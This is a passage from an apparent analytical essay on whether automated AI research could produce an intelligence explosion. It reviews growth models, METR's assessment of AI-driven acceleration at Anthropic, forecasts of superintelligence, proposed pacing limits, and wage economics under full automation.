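| 1,000 | 4.0 years | 3.3 years | 15 years |
| 1 million | 4.0 years | 3.3 years | 29 years |

In the last column the total rises without limit, so the machines never become infinitely fast. Moravec found that the dividing line is only slightly above this case, at n × log n × log log n × ....

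Recent models usually reach infinity by a different route. Under full automation, the growth equation that Chan and colleagues use becomes

dA/dt = c × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Software quality (A) becomes infinite at a finite date whenever p is above 1, which happens exactly when r is above 1. With their values for λ and β, p is 1.39. Ord objects that this equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a gain helps only once the loop is complete, for example when a company has trained a new model and started using it.

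Suppose p is 2, and both c and A start at 1. In the continuous version, A becomes infinite after one year. If the loop instead takes a full year and adds A² at the end, A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after each of the next four. A never becomes infinite in this version, because only a finite number of loops can finish before any given date.

Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these are true:

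- The times that successive loops take add up to a finite total.
- The gains from successive loops add up to infinity.

The first condition lets infinitely many loops finish by a certain date. Without the second, capability would stay below a ceiling no matter how many loops finished. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for narrowly missing the other.

The next table adapts two of his examples. Capability starts at 1 and the first loop takes a year.

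| | Enormous gains | Tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the nth loop | 1/n years | 1/n^1.01 years |
| Effect of the nth loop | Multiplies capability (A) by 2^A | Adds 1/n |
| Capability after about two years | A number with 620 digits | 3 |
| Capability after 50 years | Far larger, but finite | About 70 |
| When it becomes infinite | Never | After about 101 years |

Only the tiny gains lead to a singularity, but they would take half a century to improve the system 70-fold. So whether a model contains a singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous the growth would be.

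Real loops are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. Even where an agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, Ord expects the gains to run out unless the model itself changes. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far improvements made after pre-training could replace long training runs. In their 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes half a month. If every improvement required a three-month training run, a single run at that stage would have to produce at least six doublings, a 64-fold gain, to keep that pace.

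A minimum loop time also explains why Ord expects acceleration to settle into fast but steady exponential growth before progress plateaus. Suppose each loop doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before. Capability would become infinite after three years if loops could keep getting shorter. If no loop can take less than a month, capability reaches 512 times its starting level in that time and then keeps doubling every month, so a year later it is about two million times its starting level. The plateau might come well before any physical limit, for instance because the systems lack training data or because the AI that started the process had weaknesses.

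These conditions concern the whole future of the loop, so measurements over a few years can't confirm or rule out a singularity. Ord considers an r above 1 limited evidence for a singularity, and suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times as well.

He also warns that growth without a singularity isn't necessarily safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, a decade of progress would still arrive every year. A company six months ahead of its rival would be ahead by five years of progress at the old pace. Safety researchers who now have a year to study a generation of systems would have about five weeks.

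### How many researchers can work at once

Growth models usually assume that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone liked. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

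Suppose a project consists of 100 one-day experiments in ten rounds of ten, and each round depends on the results of the one before. One researcher would need 100 days and ten would need ten days, but a million would also need ten days. Better tools could shorten this minimum. An accurate simulation, for example, might let the researchers merge the ten rounds into five. Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the technology for using them all at once.

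The result depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps pace with the growing AI workforce, r determines whether research accelerates, as in the standard model. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the AI software improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

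Past data can't show which of these would happen, because a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large, one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But copies of the same model tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did, though he expects developers eventually to build AI teams more varied than human ones.

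Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. His argument casts more doubt on forecasts of when it will happen, since hardly anyone has studied how well AI research can be divided among agents. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start repeating each other's work.

### Tasks that AI can't yet do

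AIs doing research would also have to wait for people if there were essential work that only people could do. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a model of the whole economy. In the model, AI speeds up software research, chip research and ordinary production, and the extra output pays for more chips and more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

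Davidson and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research helps about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years. Reaching that point could take many decades if the feedback loops were only just strong enough to produce explosive growth.

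These figures leave out bottlenecks because they assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so unlimited AI work on some tasks can make up for slow human work on the rest. If the slowest tasks instead limit total output, each additional AI worker adds less and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but find that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks quickly enough.

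The earlier example of a 100-day project suggests how quickly that might have to happen. While people still do ten days of the work, the project can go at most ten times as fast. If AI takes over half of the remaining human work every year, this limit doubles every year, which is fast but steady growth. For growth to accelerate, AI has to take over a larger share of what is left each year. If it took over half in the first year, three-quarters in the second and seven-eighths in the third, the limit would rise to 20, then 80, then 640 times. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks are likely to stay hard to automate.

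The model also allows the stock of chips to grow, which eases the shortage of computing power. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Cunningham and colleagues note that higher output could pay for more chips and data. A loop that ran short of chips would advance roughly as fast as companies could build data centres, which would be slower than a software-driven explosion but much faster than most industries have ever grown.

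### Choosing what to research

Adding workers doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. A standard model without this distinction implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. This implausible result suggests that making AI researchers more efficient may not substitute for making them more capable.

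Current systems seem to lack some of the necessary abilities. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which leading agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded both attempts and firmly rejected them. Another model with different supporting software failed in the same way.

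Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have preferred work that resembled their own. But the agents started with a question that experts had already found worth asking, and an automated laboratory would have to come up with its own questions.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can distinguish good research ideas from weaker ones. Their benchmark, TASTE, contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the model must pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers first discussed their disagreements, and the benchmark includes only judgements that they felt strongly about. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The experts could also be wrong about which proposals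 are better, so the test measures agreement with them more than whether the research would succeed.

A larger benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (2026), compares AI proposals with what human researchers went on to do. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, based on the literature up to 2025. They proposed many of the tasks and methods that appeared in human papers in 2026, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below human ones, with the largest gap on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models had not found opportunities people had missed.

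Other results are more favourable to AI. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than experts did and, in some situations, predicted more accurately which research ideas would work. An automated system also wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

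AI's research judgement therefore varies, and it seems weakest on open questions where no quick test can settle whether an answer is good. Ord suggests this is because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. He adds that without such checks, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. If so, AI could become superhuman at carrying out research long before it could direct research well.

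### When these limits would prevent an explosion

Since a lasting tenfold speed-up would already count as an explosion, a limit prevents one only by taking effect early.

| Limit | When it would prevent an explosion | What it would do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, and extra labour can't replace them | Slow the explosion to the rate at which companies can add chips |
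| Time per loop | Loops stay about as long as they are now, and each brings about the same gain | Turn runaway growth into a fast exponential |
| Working in parallel | Extra AI researchers mostly repeat each other's work from the start | Delay the explosion or stop it accelerating |
| Hard tasks | People have to keep doing a large share of the essential work | Postpone the explosion until AI can do that work |

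Computing power and hard tasks are the most serious obstacles, and each makes the other worse. Suppose a company's chips allow 1,000 experiments a month. If one idea in ten works, the company gets 100 improvements, but if the tasks are harder and only one in a hundred works, it gets ten, however many AI researchers it has. Better judgement could also help to start an explosion, because raising the success rate from one in a hundred to one in ten would be worth as much to the company as ten times as many chips for experiments.

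## What measurements inside AI companies show

AI companies have evidence that outsiders lack, such as the scores of models they haven't released. The most thorough independent examination of this evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI causes most of the current speed-up. If so, the feedback loop has begun, although a loop can speed up research without being strong enough to run away.

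### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team did the work of about two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic called this "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and said it wanted outsiders to check evidence it couldn't safely publish.

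METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

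Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade, and a model can get better at them without getting better at choosing a research question. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

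Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most for predicting an intelligence explosion.

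### From 1.1 to 2.9 times

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised this estimate from about 1.7.

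The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the way the index is built. Building an index requires putting easy and hard benchmarks on one scale and deciding how far apart they are. If a model masters one benchmark in 2025 and a harder one in 2026, placing the harder one 30 points further up the scale instead of 15 doubles the measured progress. Under different assumptions of this kind, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

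The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's models have also started to get nearly everything right on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

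Some readers fitted different lines to the published chart. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suspected that much of the rise was a single jump when Anthropic built its first Mythos model, which was far better than the company's other models. A jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the points well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of that model, suggested that it might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case progress could slow again. However, METR's team reported that it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The team also found a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone.

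METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in its report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

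The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. METR also saw a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, but it conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

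METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. That seems likely but not certain, because the policy uses the fastest earlier period as its baseline, whereas METR compared the past year with an average that may include an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic.

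### Code, experiments and better models

The companies' own figures look much more dramatic than METR's. According to an October securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), each Anthropic engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In the second quarter, the figure was 8 times the level of earlier years. So code per engineer rose several-fold within months, while METR's index shows progress at only about twice the old rate.

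These figures measure different things.

| | What it measures | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | How much work people and AI systems do | Lines of code, tokens | Extra code may be wordy, unimportant or soon discarded |
| Output | What the work produces | Experiments, faster training code | Ten experiments may all fail |
| Progress | How much better the next model is | A capability index | Benchmarks miss some important abilities |

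Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that lines of code measure quantity more than quality, and that the eightfold increase in code is almost certainly larger than the true gain in productivity. But the increase may still imply a substantial gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as useful as before and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher could achieve, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In a simple version of such a model, coding has a weight of one-third in research and nothing else gets faster. Eight times as much code then doubles total output, because the cube root of eight is two.

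Figures for output are more relevant. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. These are large improvements in skills that AI research needs. But they don't let a company train its models 52 times as fast, because its engineers have presumably already made the easiest improvements to the code they actually use.

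Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year, covers a wider range of work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures who directs the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research and development would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain is probably larger, because people also use Claude for the work they direct themselves.

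Researchers' own impressions vary even more. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, but METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The technical workers who told METR (2026) that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times typically also said that it had tripled their speed. The difference may arise because people use AI to do things quickly that they wouldn't otherwise have done.

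In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was too small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, for reasons other than the survey, that the model in question was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

Experiments normally give better evidence than surveys, but AI's popularity has made them hard to run. METR (2026) had been timing software developers with and without AI. By early 2026, many refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. If the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. Some of those who did take part ran several agents at once, so nobody could reliably measure how long each task took.

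OpenAI has also published figures on its researchers' activity and output. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) summarises a November report in which researchers' token use had risen about tenfold since July and the amount of code per contributor about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 considers this evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's and its researchers should be getting a similar boost.

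This challenge is reasonable, and a shortage of computing power for experiments would produce this pattern. But a researcher who runs the same number of experiments could still learn more, for example by using AI to find mistakes before a run starts. The two companies may also differ. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

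Discoveries outside the companies are another possible check. In an August note listed in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to examine whether language models had accelerated discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A discovery is a real result, so it is harder to inflate than a count of code. These records can still mislead, because discoveries differ enormously in importance and a surge may be partly due to more people looking. They also omit algorithms that companies keep secret.

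### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra thinks METR's report is the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that the report, taken at face value, implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She first works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace.

Capability grows because companies use more computing power and find better algorithms. If the growth of computing power hasn't sped up, faster algorithmic progress has to account for the whole speedup in capability growth. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would need to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power for research matter equally, and only labour increases, the pace of algorithmic progress rises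 with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour.

If algorithms accounted for a share s of the earlier progress, algorithmic progress must be (1 + s)/s times as fast to double the overall pace.

| Share of earlier progress from algorithms | Algorithmic progress must be | Research labour must be |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | 3 times as fast | 9 times as large |
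| Two-thirds | 2.5 times as fast | 6.3 times as large |
| Nine-tenths | 2.1 times as fast | 4.5 times as large |

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep the pace at twice the old rate. After several months of this, she guesses that Anthropic's researchers may be getting about ten times as much done, as if they worked in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. That is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls, but both numbers are so uncertain that the agreement is weak support.

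If Cotra is right about the cause, the result is also evidence about whether computing power limits research. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour alone could at most double total research effort. It would then be hard to explain algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast unless Anthropic had also greatly increased its research compute or hired many more people.

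Whether a doubled pace leads to superintelligence depends on how the pace changes afterward. The table compares one scenario in which the pace stays at twice the old rate with two in which it keeps doubling.

| Pace over the next year | Progress after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 times | 6 months' worth | 1 year's worth | 2 years' worth |
| Doubles every 6 months | 6 months' worth | 1 year's worth | 3 years' worth |
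| Doubles every 3 months | 6 months' worth | 1.5 years' worth | 7.5 years' worth |

All three look the same for the first three months, and the first two look the same for six months. METR's fit uses one straight line before October 2025 and a steeper one afterwards, so it supports a higher pace but isn't evidence that the pace is still rising. dprkay suspects that the pace is still rising, and that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice that rate. If so, the line should keep getting steeper as Anthropic adds new models to the index.

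Mowshowitz reads the report much as Cotra does. He writes that a simple extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, and that METR found no clear bottleneck. The report didn't surprise him, but he was surprised that it surprised others, including some people at METR and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also allows that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the companies could stop or be made to stop.

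He quotes a calculation by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. On this trend, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The dates depend on the shape of the curve. The share grew about 26-fold in half a year, but it can't keep growing at that rate because it would pass 100% within another three months. The last few per cent may also be the hardest to automate.

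*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is significant because METR had access to information that most forecasters lack. But Anthropic removed the details, and a bottleneck may become obvious only once everything else has sped up. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" there.

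### One speed-up for each company

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers the best sceptical explanation. In mid-to-late 2024, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast as before. This was around the time that OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The faster rise came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast.

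If AI were compounding its own progress, the leading company's pace should have doubled in 2024 and then again. Instead, each company's pace seems to have doubled once. So nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough then.

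This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025, but it is harder to reconcile with its judgement that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration. A new training method usually brings its largest gains early, so something else may be keeping the pace up a year later. But OpenAI's progress after 2024 suggests that reasoning training can keep producing gains for years if a company keeps giving it more computing power. METR saw evidence on this that it can't share, so its judgement deserves some weight, but the question is still open.

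A second rise in the pace would be much better evidence of compounding. If, by late 2027, Anthropic's models were improving four times as fast as they were before October 2025, without faster growth in computing power, the late arrival of one training method would be unlikely to explain it. If the pace were still about double, the sceptics would have the better case.

### *AI 2027* against events

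Mowshowitz estimates that events are several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. AI systems outperform the best human programmers by March 2027.

The scenario's figures cover algorithmic progress alone, while METR's doubling refers to the pace of overall capability growth. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling that pace requires algorithmic progress about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If so, Anthropic would have nearly reached the scenario's January figure in October. If the overall pace is only 1.3 times the old one, which METR considered possible, algorithmic progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. That is the scenario's figure for early 2026, so events would be more than half a year behind the scenario.

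So by METR's central estimate, the scenario's forecast from April 2025 was accurate, though many people at the time thought it far too fast. But growth from 1.5 to 3 times is the scenario's slow phase. Its most important predictions are for 2027, when the acceleration is supposed to compound, and nobody can check them yet. Being right about the pace of research also wouldn't confirm the scenario's political predictions.

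### Delays and proposed limits

The companies have started to treat their own speed as a danger. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

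The delay may have little effect on the overall pace, because smaller-scale research continues. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The time could still be valuable if Anthropic uses it to fix specific security problems.

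Another of Amodei's measures targets the feedback loop directly. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If the wait added its full length to each loop, a 90-day loop would take about 16% longer and a 30-day loop about 47% longer, so a fixed wait slows a fast loop more than a slow one. The slowdown could be smaller in practice because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

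On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the model improves to a one-in-four chance.

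Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text. So a company could stay below the limit while its models became far better at AI research.

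Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated, and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of those models. His account also lowers Cotra's estimate of how much AI is helping researchers. If algorithms supplied nine-tenths of earlier progress, doubling the pace of progress would take about 4.5 times as much research labour, compared with about 9 times if they supplied only half. Neither figure allows for new ideas becoming harder to find.

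## Whether ownership, law and demand for people would protect humans

Limits on AI development might delay when machines can do nearly all work, but they wouldn't determine what people would live on afterwards. Most people now depend on wages, their own or a relative's. They could also live on property, on money that voters make governments pay them, or on what they earn from people who prefer dealing with a human.

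### Wages and comparative advantage

A worker can keep a job even if a machine is better at everything. Suppose a server running an AI system can fix 60 computer programs or answer 30 phone calls in an hour, while a person can fix one program or answer ten calls. The server could fix two programs in the time it takes to answer one call, while the person could do only a tenth of a repair in the time they take to answer one. The person therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in answering calls.

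Now suppose there are ten servers and customers make 30 calls an hour. Without people, one server answers the calls and the other nine fix 540 programs. Because computing power is scarce, it is worth hiring three people to answer the calls so that all ten servers can fix programs, which raises the total to 600.

The example also shows the limit on people's pay. A person handles ten calls in an hour and a server handles them in 20 minutes, so nobody will pay the person more per hour than a third of a server's hourly rent.

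| Situation | Rent of a server per hour | Most a person can earn per hour | What a person needs per hour to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power is scarce | $60 | $20 | $8 |
| Companies can copy servers cheaply | $6 | $2 | $8 |
| Data centres bid up the price of land and energy | $60 | $20 | $30 |

The person has the same comparative advantage in every row but earns enough to live on only in the first. Cheap servers would also make many goods cheaper, though perhaps not food and housing. One reply to *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today, even though comparative advantage applies to them too.

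Matthew Barnett makes the general case in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is machines and buildings, and W is land, which nobody can make more of. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. The next table uses a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1 and holds technology constant.

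| Change | Wage compared with before | Rent of land compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much labour | 40% | 4 times |
| 10 times as much labour and machinery | 79% | 8 times |
| 1 million times as much of both | 25% | 250,000 times |

In the last row, technology would have to become four times as good to restore the wage. But better technology raises land rents in the same proportion, so an hour's wage would still rent only a millionth as much land as before. People would have to grow food on far less land, or own land themselves.

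Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages high for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people might still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

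### The analogy with horses

No economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. Comparative advantage didn't keep most working horses employed once engines could do their work. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

Unlike a horse, a displaced worker can learn a new trade. Smith observes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that neither digital media marketing nor dance therapy was a job in 1950, and that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. This is a good reason to doubt that partial automation causes lasting unemployment, but a weaker one once machines can learn the new tasks too.

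*Learning more from horse employment history* describes a toy model in which the outcome depends on how quickly technology that replaces workers improves compared with technology that makes them more productive. If the technology that replaces workers improves by 10% or more a year and the other by 1% to 2%, human labour eventually becomes obsolete. At 10% and 1.5%, a machine that began with a hundredth of a worker's output per dollar would catch up in about 57 years.

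The analogy with horses is weakest outside the labour market. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the companies whose machines replace them and vote to tax those machines, so they could lose their jobs without sharing the fate of horses.

### Two models of wages under full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat work as a collection of small tasks of differing complexity. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so workers can earn a great deal from those that machines can't yet do while machines are plentiful.

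Workers keep this advantage as long as

machines per worker > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and one unit of machinery does as much as one worker. With ten units of machinery per worker, the advantage disappears when Φ reaches 10/11, or about 91%. A worker then earns no more than one unit of machinery. In one of their examples, wages fall by about 85% as Φ rises from 83% to 91%, after a long period in which automation had raised them.

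Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios.

| Scenario | Assumption | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
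| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages recover in the last scenario because people save and invest until machines are plentiful again, which makes workers scarce. But limited natural resources can prevent this recovery. When Korinek and Suh assumed that a fixed resource such as land receives a tenth of all income, wages in their model peaked after about ten years, even under business as usual.

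Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches more cheerful-sounding conclusions in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts, which doesn't have to.

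Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of this work for people, because a fixed number of workers would then hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because replacing them isn't worth the computing power. For both kinds of work, the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person sets a maximum wage, as in the phone call example.

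Let H be the computing power needed to replace all human work and Q the computing power that exists. Labour's share of national income is then at most

H / (Q + H)

If Q is 99 times H, workers receive at most 1% of income, compared with around 60% in the United States today. This can happen without their wages falling, because output can grow faster than wages.

Restrepo estimates the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. On these figures, computing capacity would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match eight billion brains. If it doubled every seven months, as the stock of AI chips has recently done, that would take roughly 8 to 13 years. Better algorithms could shorten this by letting machines do the same work with fewer operations.

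Restrepo also finds that total wages would be higher than before AI. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must pay them at least that much. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for other scarce resources, such as land, though he expects AI to expand the supply of some of them.

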